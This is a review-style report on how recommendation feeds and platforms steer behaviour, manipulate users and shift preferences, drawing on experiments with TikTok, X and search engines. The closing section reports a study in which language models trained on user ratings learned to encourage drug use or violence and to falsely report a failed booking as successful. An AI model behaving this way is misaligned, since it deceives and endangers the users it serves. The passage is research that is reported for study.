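The large estimates of consumer surplus depend on asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up an app while everyone else keeps it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong comparison for products that people use because others do. They call a product a *product market trap* if people feel pressured to use it because others do, but would prefer that it didn't exist.

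They tested for such traps among more than 1,000 American college students. The students first said how much money they would want to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers would later offer a randomly chosen amount only to students who had asked for that much or less, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. The students then valued two other situations, one in which the researchers also asked the other participating students at their university to deactivate, and one in which all of them did.

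| Current users' answers, for four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted to quit when some others probably would too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would *pay* for all participants at their university to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who put a negative value on the app when everyone could quit together | 60% | 46% |
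| Share who said they would prefer a world without the app | 33% | 57% |

By the usual measure, TikTok is worth $55 a month to its average user in this sample. Yet the same average user would pay $24 to leave it if the other users left too. Students who didn't use TikTok would pay more on average for its users to leave, and including them raises the average to $43. Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who would prefer a world without an app why they still used it. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. Only 5% of participants said they would prefer a world without Maps, which has no social side.

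The freedom to leave protects people much less in this situation, because each friend who joins makes life off the app worse. In the Kleinberg model, this lowers W. In the worked example at p = 0.9, the user's visits are worth 1 more to her than staying away. If W fell from 1 to 0.5 because all her friends had moved to the app, the difference would rise to 10.5. The app would seem far more valuable to her because her alternatives had got worse, even though the app itself hadn't improved.

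The Instagram result is weaker than the TikTok result, since fewer than half of Instagram's users put a negative value on it. College students also feel more social pressure than most adults, and four weeks is a short time to be without an app. But these students answered with money at stake, so the usual complaint about surveys doesn't apply to the main finding. A person's decision to quit also can't show whether they would prefer everyone to quit.

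### Why better prediction doesn't help

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) defines *functional misalignment* as a systematic mismatch between what designers optimise a system to do, which is predict observable behaviour, and the human goals those predictions are supposed to serve. Lerman attributes it to three mechanisms. First, quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so systems learn mainly from those reactions. Second, the systems' predictions determine what people see, and people's reactions to it become the next round of data. Third, when millions of people use the same system, these loops can produce effects that no one intended, such as political hostility.

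MusicLab, an experiment Lerman describes, shows that the loop can occur without personalisation. Participants chose songs by unknown artists from a list ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs took most of the downloads, but identical versions of the experiment produced different hits, and a song's quality, as judged by a separate group who couldn't see the rankings, was a poor guide to its success. Participants made real choices, but those choices depended heavily on which songs happened to gain early downloads.

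Lerman's paper presents a theory and no new data. It tries to explain both polarisation and the decline in teenagers' mental health, which goes further than the evidence supports, and Lerman acknowledges that the evidence on mental health is disputed. The narrower point about prediction seems right. A more accurate model of session length would only help the operator in the Kleinberg example reach p = 10/11 sooner, and more records of the same behaviour wouldn't help either. The operator needs a different kind of evidence, and the obvious way to get it is to ask people.

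### Feeds built on what people say

Milli and colleagues used their survey to see what such a feed might look like. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a participant had seen as 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then selected the ten with the highest scores. This selection was less partisan than Twitter's feed, contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility between political groups, and left readers happier.

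But almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. So a feed that gave people what they said they wanted could leave them hearing less from people they disagree with. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. When they added a value of their own to what users had asked for, by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, the selection contained much less hostility without showing people more of their own side.

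Two projects from 2026 let people say more than yes or no to single posts. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, had 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 design a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants rated their feeds as more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement, and their feeds drew on more reliable news sources. They traded accuracy and diversity against what their imaginary reader would find relevant and fun. The researchers chose to interview only people whose stated and revealed preferences differed, so the interviews cannot show how common the gap is. In the screening survey, only 4 of the 38 people who passed the other checks showed no gap, which hints that the gap is common.

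*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension that changes people's actual YouTube Shorts feeds. A user might ask for more science facts or fewer video game clips. The extension occasionally prompts users to say whether a particular video fits their request, and suggests new requests based on their behaviour. It then inserts and removes videos, and simulates viewing behaviour so that YouTube's own algorithm adjusts as well.

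In a ten-day trial with 15 people, some used Compass and others used a version without its prompts, in which they had to state their preferences and start any change to the feed themselves. Videos that users wanted to see made up 49.3% of the feed with Compass and 20.3% with the other version. They took up 58.7% of viewing time with Compass and 21.0% without it. People in the Compass group revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, while those in the other group almost never did, and some of them forgot that the tool was there. The trial was very small, but if low-quality viewing simply revealed what these people liked, changing the feed should have made less difference to what they watched.

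### How far to trust what people say

Stated preferences also have problems. People may give answers that make them look good, which is why Kim and colleagues had participants design a feed for somebody else. People also get tired of surveys, and Milli and colleagues could not rule out that this affected their participants' ratings. Barua and colleagues point out that many people haven't yet worked out what they want from a feed.

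People's answers about what they want can mislead. In the campus experiment, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, but 60% put a negative value on it when everyone at their university could quit together. The questions are not quite the same, since a month without TikTok on one campus is a much smaller change than a world without it. But a wish to sound virtuous can't explain the gap, because it would have led more users to say they preferred a world without TikTok than to put a negative value on it. That did happen with Instagram, where 57% said they would prefer a world without it and 46% put a negative value on it, so the bias doesn't run in one direction.

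These are reasons to check what people say against other evidence, but they don't make behaviour a reliable guide to what people want. Findings are best supported when people's considered statements agree with choices that require some sacrifice, as when people say they use their phones too much and then pay for a tool that stops them. A survey answer alone is weaker evidence, and so is an extra minute of viewing, particularly when the operator chose the videos to keep people watching.

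People who say they want political tweets mainly from their own side may really want that, even after reflection, but other citizens could still object to a feed that gave it to them.

The charge of paternalism is strongest against critics who would replace users' choices with their own. It has little force against screen-time limits or a tool like Compass, because users decide what they want and the software helps them keep to it. The effect of such tools in ordinary use is less certain. Allcott and colleagues guided participants in setting limits that matched their goals, and they expect that merely offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

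## How a system steers behaviour, and by how much

*Steering* means changing what people do by changing what a system shows, offers or decides. It differs from prediction, which estimates what people would do anyway. A person who sets a screen-time limit is steering her own behaviour in a direction she chose, but operators constantly steer other people and usually choose the direction themselves. Steering includes helpful reminders as well as threats, and people have reason to object to only some of it.

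### Five ways to sell a delivery pass

Suppose a supermarket wants customers of its delivery app to buy a £60 annual pass. One customer, Priya, has a baby and paid £84 in delivery fees last year. The supermarket could influence her in at least five ways. The definitions of persuasion, nudging and coercion below follow *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019).

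- *Persuasion* offers someone reasons that they can think about and evaluate. The app tells Priya that she would have saved £24 with the pass. A chatbot that made the same argument in conversation would also be persuading her.
- A *nudge* is a deliberate change to the setting in which someone chooses, made in order to influence the choice. The term comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. The app ticks the box for the pass in advance, and Priya can untick it with one tap.
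- A *hypernudge*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung's term, is a nudge that software keeps adjusting to each person as it collects data about them. The app tries different wordings and times on Priya, and settles on Thursday evenings, when she tends to accept offers.
- *Manipulation* gets around a person's judgement. The data show that Priya dreads running out of baby formula. Whenever she orders some, the app puts a "low stock" warning next to the pass, although the pass does nothing to secure her any formula.
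- *Coercion* restricts someone's options until only one is reasonable. The app stops delivering to customers without a pass while Priya is recovering from an operation and no other shop will deliver to her.

The boundaries are blurry, especially around nudges. Susser and colleagues think that whether a nudge is manipulative depends on whether it is hidden, and on whether it exploits a weakness or helps to correct one. Nutrition labels are fine because they help shoppers notice what they are buying. Putting the healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, though its benefits might still justify it. A pre-ticked box works mainly on customers who don't look closely, so it seems closer to the cafeteria than to the label. Personalisation also makes a nudge harder to spot. Even if Priya notices the ticked box, she can't see that the app made her neighbour a different offer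 at a different hour.

### Hidden influence and indifferent influence

According to Susser and colleagues, manipulating people means influencing their decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by looking for it. A manipulator can lie, but can also play on fears and desires without saying anything false. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation always does some harm, even when it leads to a better choice, because it damages the process of deciding. If an app secretly steers someone towards better food, she gets healthier but understands her own behaviour less well.

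Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that people can often recognise manipulation. In one of his examples, Zaire, who works in online marketing, is about to turn thirty and starts seeing adverts for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her plans not to have children. In another, Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter are trying to provoke an emotional reaction, but she still comes away from her feed more resentful.

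Klenk also argues that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend too much on the victim. If Priya notices the trick with the stock warning, it no longer counts as manipulation, although the supermarket has done nothing differently. Governments might conclude that they should teach people to spot tricks and leave the firms alone. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by separating trying to manipulate someone from succeeding, so a trick that Priya spots is a failed attempt. But this distinction doesn't cover Marianne, whose feed affects her even though she understands it.

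In Klenk's own definition, a manipulator both aims to get someone to do, think or feel something and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons that the person has for doing so. He first called this careless influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he calls it indifference, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

On the hidden-influence account, the app could end the manipulation by clearly telling customers that it times its offers for when they are most likely to accept, but on Klenk's account the manipulation would continue.

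Klenk's definition is broad. Parents of small children often use whatever works, and Klenk accepts that this is manipulation but suspects that it is often permissible. His definition even covers the honest message about saving £24, if the supermarket chose it only because it sold the most passes and would just as readily have used a false alarm. That sounds odd because Priya got a good reason and acted on it, but Klenk is defining what a manipulator does and leaves open what it takes for someone to have been manipulated. Indifference seems the better standard for judging the supermarket's conduct, but what Priya lost depends more on whether she would still approve of the sale if she knew how the app had made it.

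### Manipulation that nobody planned

Perhaps nobody at the supermarket thought of the stock warning. Engineers could give the software a set of messages and the objective of selling passes, and let it test which message works on whom. It might end up showing stock warnings to anxious parents without any employee knowing.

The hidden-influence account requires intention, so on a strict reading the stock warning isn't manipulation. That is an uncomfortable result, because a firm could escape the charge by not looking at what its software does. Klenk's account handles the case better. It counts the warning as manipulation because the supermarket wants Priya to buy the pass and doesn't care whether the message gives her a reason to. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a blog post on the same problem, proposes to look at influence that is non-accidental. The warning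 qualifies, since it is on Priya's screen because similar warnings sold passes. An optimiser can therefore produce manipulation that nobody specifically intended. The manipulator is the supermarket, so this doesn't require software to have intentions.

Showing that an operator manipulates people does not show how much the manipulation changes their behaviour. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy has to test whether it does.

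### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far an operator could change people's behaviour. For each change that the operator could make to its system, work out how far each person's behaviour would move from where it is now, and average over everyone. *Performative power* is the largest of these averages. In symbols:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], summed over every u in U

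- U is the group of people in question, and |U| is how many there are.
- F is the set of changes that the operator could make, and f is one of them.
- z(u) is what person u does now, and z_f(u) is what u would do under the change f.
- dist is a measure of how different two patterns of behaviour are.
- E is the expected value, which allows for chance in how people behave.
- sup, short for supremum, is in effect the maximum.

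Suppose four people each watch 30 minutes of video a day. Under a new ranking, they would watch 40, 20, 30 and 30 minutes. Their average viewing time would still be 30 minutes, but each person's viewing time would change by an average of (10 + 10 + 0 + 0)/4 = 5 minutes. If no other available ranking would produce a larger average change, the platform's performative power over their viewing time is 5 minutes.

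Competition authorities usually have to define a market before they can measure a firm's power in it, which is hard when the service is free and serves advertisers as well as users. To measure performative power, an investigator doesn't need to define the market or know the firm's objective. Performative power, P, is the largest effect among all possible changes, so the effect of any single change is a lower bound on P.

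How much a system steers behaviour depends on which behaviour the investigator chooses to measure. A platform may have a lot of power over which video people watch next and hardly any over how they vote. Hardt and colleagues stress that power is not the same as harm. For example, a search engine that puts the right answer at the top changes what many people click on, and most people are glad that it does.

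### Two ways to predict well

Operators mostly describe their systems as predicting what people want. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain that once predictions affect behaviour, an operator can make them accurate either by *learning* what people already do or by *steering* them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

Suppose a video app has to guess whether each viewer will choose football or cooking tonight, and 60% currently choose football. If the app guesses football for everyone, it is wrong 40% of the time. The operator could study viewers' histories to learn who likes cooking, which might cut the error to 20% without changing what anyone watches. Or, without learning anything about individual viewers, it could keep guessing football for everyone and put football at the top of every screen. If 85% then choose football, the error falls to 15%.

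Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error into two parts to show the difference:

Error after release = error on today's behaviour + change in error because behaviour changes

For the crude guess with football at the top, this gives 0.15 = 0.40 + (0.15 − 0.40). Learning reduces the first term, and steering makes the second negative. Hardt and colleagues prove that the gain from steering is at most 4LP, where P is performative power and L is how fast the error can change as behaviour changes. If P is close to zero, the operator can do little better than learn from the data it has.

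A/B testing is on the steering side of this distinction, because operators choose between versions based on what people do after the change. An operator that chooses its rankings this way is selecting them for their effect on people's behaviour, even if it says it only gives people what they want.

### Why personalisation raises it and competition lowers it

Hardt and colleagues study these questions in a model where people change something about themselves to get a good result from an algorithm if the result is worth the effort. Suppose a video platform that previously ignored length starts to promote only videos above a minimum length. Promotion is worth ten hours of work to each creator, and each extra minute of video takes an hour to make. Ana's videos last 5 minutes and Ben's last 12.

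| Rule | Minutes Ana adds | Minutes Ben adds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 15 minutes for everyone | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Minimum of 22 minutes for everyone | 0, because it isn't worth it | 10 | 5 |
| Minimum of 15 for Ana and 22 for Ben | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A single minimum can move the two of them by at most 6.5 minutes on average. With a separate rule for each, the platform can push both to the point where promotion is worth no more to them than the effort it takes. Hardt and colleagues prove that, in this model, full personalisation always gives the operator the most performative power possible.

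An alternative weakens that power. If another platform offered Ana and Ben something worth six hours of work, they would put in at most four hours to stay, and even personal minimums would move them by only 4 minutes. In the model, two firms that offer perfect substitutes each have zero performative power. This result assumes that people always choose the firm that offers them the better deal. Students who stay on Instagram because their friends are there don't behave like that, so a rival photo app might do little to reduce Instagram's power over them.

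### What a change of position does to clicks

Hardt and colleagues took an estimate of how an advert's position affects clicks from an earlier study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015). Search engines rank adverts by a score, so comparing adverts that only just won the top slot with those that only just missed it isolates the effect of position. Adverts in the second slot averaged about 0.0233 clicks each time they appeared, and the top slot brought 0.0048 more, an increase of roughly 21%.

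The search engine's performative power over these clicks is therefore at least 0.0048, assuming that the adverts one person sees don't affect what others click on. That is only about five extra clicks per thousand impressions, but an advertiser would still care about an increase of a fifth. Swapping two adverts is also one of the mildest changes a search engine can make to a results page.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured search engines' power more directly with a browser extension called Powermeter. It randomly rearranged Google and Bing results before users saw them, imitating updates to the search algorithm. Some arrangements changed the order of ordinary results, and others tested the effect of favoured positions such as advert and shopping boxes. The European Commission's case against Google over its shopping service depended on how much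 such positioning moves traffic between websites. Because the arrangements were random, the researchers could use the tens of thousands of clicks they collected to set a lower bound on the search engines' power, without needing either company's cooperation.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Clicking takes little effort, so a system may change what people click on without affecting anything they care about. A change in their political opinions would be stronger evidence of influence, but the audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues didn't track whether people's opinions changed over time.

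In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. 4,965 people completed the study.

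About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The study therefore tested the effects of both switching the algorithm on for people who weren't using it and switching it off for people who were.

| Difference from people who stayed on their old feed, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
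| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off had no measurable effect. The switching-off experiment had about three times as many people, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference. Neither change affected which party people identified with or their *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly they feel about their own party than about the other.

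### Why switching it off didn't undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first hundred posts in each of their feeds. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological one, but only 3% more liberal posts. It also contained 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations.

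People who had the algorithm switched on began to follow more conservative activists, but not more liberal ones. As a result, their chronological feeds, which don't use the algorithm, contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts by the end than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout. Someone who switches the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it led her to and reads their posts.

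This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The researchers assigned feeds at random but not the accounts that people followed. People who had been on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were older and better educated than the others, and used X more for news. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups may still have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much people liked to be in control.

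These results partly support scepticism about the power of feeds. The shift in opinions was small, party affiliation did not measurably change, and Democrats' views hardly moved. People also chose which accounts to follow. But seven weeks is a short time, and a system with millions of users can matter politically even if it shifts each user's views only slightly.

### Experiments on other feeds

In a large study during the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. This changed the political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, which had no detectable effect on political attitudes on X either. The Meta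 result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when people start using an algorithmic feed. Meta's algorithms may still have had a different effect from X's, since the two companies' feeds promote different things to different people.

Studies in which people stopped using Facebook fit the explanation about followed accounts, because leaving the site also cuts people off from those accounts. In 2018, leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In 2020, it seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance.

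A 2025 experiment changed X's feed more selectively, using a browser extension to move posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down within the algorithmic feed. This changed how people felt about the other party. The result is consistent with the finding that X's own algorithm didn't affect polarisation, because Gauthier and colleagues compared X's existing feed with having no algorithm, while the re-ranking experiment tested a feed that X could have built. Performative power depends on the largest effect among all the changes an operator could make, so X can have power over polarisation even if it wasn't using that power in 2023.

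### Effects that nobody chose

The experiment doesn't show how much of the shift towards conservative views, if any, was intended by anyone at X. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, as one would expect from a system built to raise engagement. If conservative activists write posts that people react to, such a system will promote them whatever its owner thinks. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform. But Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on the owner's preferences, and a platform can change its algorithm at any time without telling researchers.

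If X changed some of its users' opinions only as a by-product of steering them towards engagement, it was not steering them towards a political goal. Changing the feed was still steering, because it changed whom they followed and what they thought.

X's lack of a plan matters more for blaming X than for judging what happened to its users. A user who objects to how the feed changed her opinions has the same objection whether or not X intended the change. Another user may think the activists had good arguments, so for him the feed passes the endorsement test.

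Blame can also change over time. X's managers may not have known about the effect in 2023, but an operator that reads about such an effect in a scientific journal and keeps the same ranking has decided to accept it.

### The British government's adverts

British public bodies often state that their targeted adverts are meant to change behaviour. For *Influence government*, Collier, Flynn and colleagues (2022) collected 154 public documents on the practice, from training materials to descriptions of single campaigns. They found that campaigns to change behaviour had become a core part of government communications, with specialist teams in many departments.

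The campaigns include several of the kinds of influence in the supermarket example. The National Crime Agency bought Google adverts aimed at gamers aged 14 to 20. When they searched for services that knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, they saw an advert saying that these services were illegal and that the agency could take action against buyers. This is mostly persuasion, backed by the threat of the law. The Home Office used data on recent candle purchases to play fire safety messages through the buyers' smart speakers. *Study finds government using personal data to target messages* (Hitchcock, 2021) reports that this example came from the government's own communications podcast. The advice was presumably sound, and most people might approve of it, but a listener would have struggled to work out why she was hearing it. The Home Office also secretly funded SuperSisters,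 a culture website for Muslim teenagers. This is closer to manipulation on the hidden-influence account, since readers didn't know who was trying to influence them.

*Influence government, platform power and the patchwork profile* (Collier, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) examines 15,325 adverts that 363 British public bodies placed on Facebook and Instagram. Meta doesn't let advertisers select people by religion or ethnicity, so public bodies combined other categories to reach the same groups. The researchers call these combinations *patchwork profiles*. To invite Muslim residents to a meeting about hate crime, Tower Hamlets Council in London selected people with interests such as hijab fashion and Islamic dietary laws, and people who were especially active online during Ramadan. It excluded those interested in drinking or gambling. Recruitment adverts for the intelligence services reached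 young Black people through their universities and postcodes.

Many residents would probably endorse these aims, and a council has to reach victims of hate crime to help them. Collier and colleagues also see a risk in not using such adverts, because scammers and extremists use the same tools and the state may have a duty to counter them. But they found serious problems in how public bodies use the adverts. A targeted advert is in principle visible only to the people it targets, so other people can't see it and complain about it as they could with a billboard. Some targeted groups have also reacted angrily when they discovered a campaign, which can damage their trust in the government.

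It is also hard to tell whether the campaigns work. A shop can count sales, but a department trying to reduce fires or extremism has no such simple measure. Some of the better evidence comes from the National Crime Agency's six-month campaign, during which purchases of these attacks stopped growing in Britain but rose sharply in comparable countries. However, this comparison lacks random assignment.

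Public bodies don't fully control who sees their adverts either. Meta's software runs an auction for each space and shifts an advert towards the people who respond to it, who may be very different from those the advertiser wanted to reach. This doesn't matter to a shoe company if it sells more shoes, but when a council pays to reach likely victims of hate crime, Meta may instead show the advert to whoever is most likely to click.

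## When a system changes what people believe and want

X's algorithm may have changed some users' opinions only as a by-product of promoting posts that drew likes. But changing what people want can also help a system reach its objective, because people with some preferences are easier to please than people with others.

### Why changing someone's taste can pay

Suppose a video app shows Maya one clip a day and is designed to maximize her clicks. She clicks on gardening clips 50% of the time and on true-crime clips 30% of the time. Gardening clips don't change her taste, but once the app has shown her one true-crime clip, she likes the genre more and clicks on later true-crime clips 80% of the time.

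| What the app shows | Expected clicks on day 1 | Expected clicks on day 2 | Total over 2 days | Total over 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening every day | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| True crime every day | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

If the app maximises only today's clicks, it shows Maya gardening, which she prefers. Engineers call such a system *myopic*. If it maximises clicks over two days, it starts with true crime, because the change in her taste gains more clicks on day 2 than the app loses on day 1.

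Engineers can build the second kind of app with *reinforcement learning*, which trains software to maximise its total reward over a series of actions. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues observed in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that feeds had traditionally optimised for immediate engagement, but that more were optimising for long-term engagement.

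Operators can have good reasons to optimize over a longer horizon. Clickbait gets clicks today but loses users' trust later, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reports that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. A shorter horizon would remove the app's incentive to change Maya's taste for later gain, but it could also bring back clickbait.

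### What simulated feeds learn to do

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave the name *auto-induced distributional shift* to the general phenomenon of an algorithm changing the people or data that it will later have to predict. A news site can cause it by changing readers' interests, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The shift can also be desirable. A collision alarm is meant to make drivers brake, which changes the alarm's own data.

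A myopic system, one trained only on its immediate reward, can still learn to exploit such opportunities. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point but raises its next reward by a full point. Myopic programs trained on their own learned not to cooperate, as intended. The researchers then ran many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Many programs now learned to cooperate, although each copy still trained only on its immediate reward. This happened because copies that had cooperated earlier tended to have high scores when the selection took place.

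In a simulated news service, the same selection method made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The researchers programmed every article shown to increase interest in its topic, so the result doesn't show how real readers respond. But it does suggest a problem with A/B tests, because an operator that keeps whichever feed scores best after a month is selecting in much the same way. The operator could end up with a feed that scores well by changing its users' interests, even though its model predicts only the next click.

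Carroll and colleagues studied *induced preference shifts*, the changes in users' preferences that a particular feed causes. Their simulated users gradually came to like what the feed was good at providing. A feed trained by reinforcement learning scored 7.49 for engagement, which reflected users' shifted preferences, while a myopic feed scored 5.71. When the researchers scored the chosen items by users' original preferences instead, the reinforcement learning feed got −0.08 and the myopic feed got 1.99.

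Carroll and colleagues propose that operators estimate these shifts before they release a feed and penalise any that fall outside a set of "safe" shifts. One benchmark for safety is how preferences would develop if the feed recommended items at random. With the penalty, the long-horizon feed's engagement fell to 5.28, but its score by the original preferences rose to 6.21. The method is deliberately cautious, so it would also penalise a feed that introduced someone to music they were glad to discover.

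*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines user tampering in politics. A feed tampers with users when it manipulates their opinions to get more engagement later. The paper's test compares what the feed learned to recommend with what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two ever differ, the feed is exploiting its influence. By this standard, the two-day app tampers with Maya, because it would have shown her gardening if her taste had been fixed.

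Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated users who each received 30 posts from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The researchers assumed that seeing the other side's posts makes people more partisan, as some field research suggests. The software learned to identify a user's side and then show mostly posts from the other side, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half of the session it switched to the user's own side, whose posts now got more clicks. It didn't do this to centrists, whose preferences it couldn't shift.

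A much simpler strategy earned about as many clicks. It chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best. So tampering gained the simulated operator very few extra clicks, but repeated training runs kept producing it.

All three teams simulated users whose tastes software could change, so their results show that training can find such strategies, but not that any real feed uses one. The X experiment showed that a real feed can shift opinions, but it could not establish whether the shift increased engagement.

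Users may also resist. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model a user who clicks less whenever her opinion has moved too far from where it began. They prove that if the recommendations and her friends' opinions stay far enough from her original view, her probability of clicking falls towards zero, so the feed eventually stops affecting her directly. It can still influence her through friends who click, and she loses whatever she enjoyed about it. Resisting also requires her to notice that her opinion has changed and remember what it was, which is hard if it moves slightly each week.

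### Which preferences should count

On day 1, Maya might have been dismayed to learn that she would soon watch murder stories every evening. After ten days, she would be annoyed if the app went back to gardening. Her considered judgements before and after the change may conflict, and then the result of the endorsement test depends on which one is used.

Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He values the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at 100. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will convert him. Before he is converted, Bob wants never to see such material, even if he would come to like it, but afterwards he always wants to see it.

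Following people's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will act to keep him one, and will bring him back if he starts to have doubts. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into a life he would then hate.

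Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences a system should serve. Each either permits influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the system can do very little. One cautious rule allows the system to act only if the person would prefer the result to having no system, whichever preferences they ended up with. That would protect Bob from conversion, but it would also stop a system from helping people give up beliefs they are attached to.

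The same numbers can also describe something good. Suppose the system gives Bob piano lessons, and he values the first at −100 and the later ones at 100. Most people would approve of this conversion, so the numbers alone can't explain why the other one is objectionable. The explanation also has to include how the system changed his preferences.

### Education, advertising and value capture

Teachers change what pupils want, often before the pupils can understand the change well enough to agree to it. A girl who thinks poetry is pointless may love it after two years with a good teacher. Her later approval carries some weight because she has learned to judge poems for herself, and could have finished the course still disliking them and able to explain why. But if a school teaches a doctrine and punishes questions about it, its graduates' approval carries as little weight as that of the citizens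 in Huxley's *Brave New World*.

Advertising has also changed people's wants for generations. A man who had no interest in expensive watches sees enough adverts to want one, buys it and is pleased with it. If he would still want the watch after a year away from the adverts, he has little to complain about. An objection to Maya's app may also apply to the watch adverts, but the app's influence is harder to spot, as with the supermarket's offers to Priya. The man knows what an advert is and who paid for it, and everyone who opens the same magazine sees the same page. Maya sees what looks like a selection of clips she might enjoy, while the app learns from her responses and adjusts what it shows.

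The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a change that can happen without personalisation, which he calls *value capture*. People start out with rich and subtle values, enter a setting that offers simplified, usually numerical versions of them, and come to reason from those versions instead. In one of his examples, a woman buys a fitness tracker because she wants to be healthier and enjoy being outdoors. A year later she turns down a swim with friends because the tracker counts only steps. Someone who joins a social network to discuss ideas can similarly end up pursuing likes and followers.

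Value capture makes people's later judgement less reliable. If someone asks this woman whether the tracker has been good for her, she may answer that she now walks 12,000 steps a day. She is sincere, but she is judging the tracker by its own measure. A better question is what she wanted from the steps and whether she is getting it. If she says that counting steps got her out of the house when nothing else did, she has used a crude measure well and hasn't been captured by it.

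### Assistants trained to please

Feeds mostly select content other people made, while assistants write a new reply for each user, so they can adapt to that person's beliefs. *Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy. Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people often rate agreement highly.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the models learned it within a few rounds of training. In conversations modelled on therapy, the models encouraged users who felt drawn to drugs or violence. In a booking task, they told users that a booking had succeeded when the software had returned an error.

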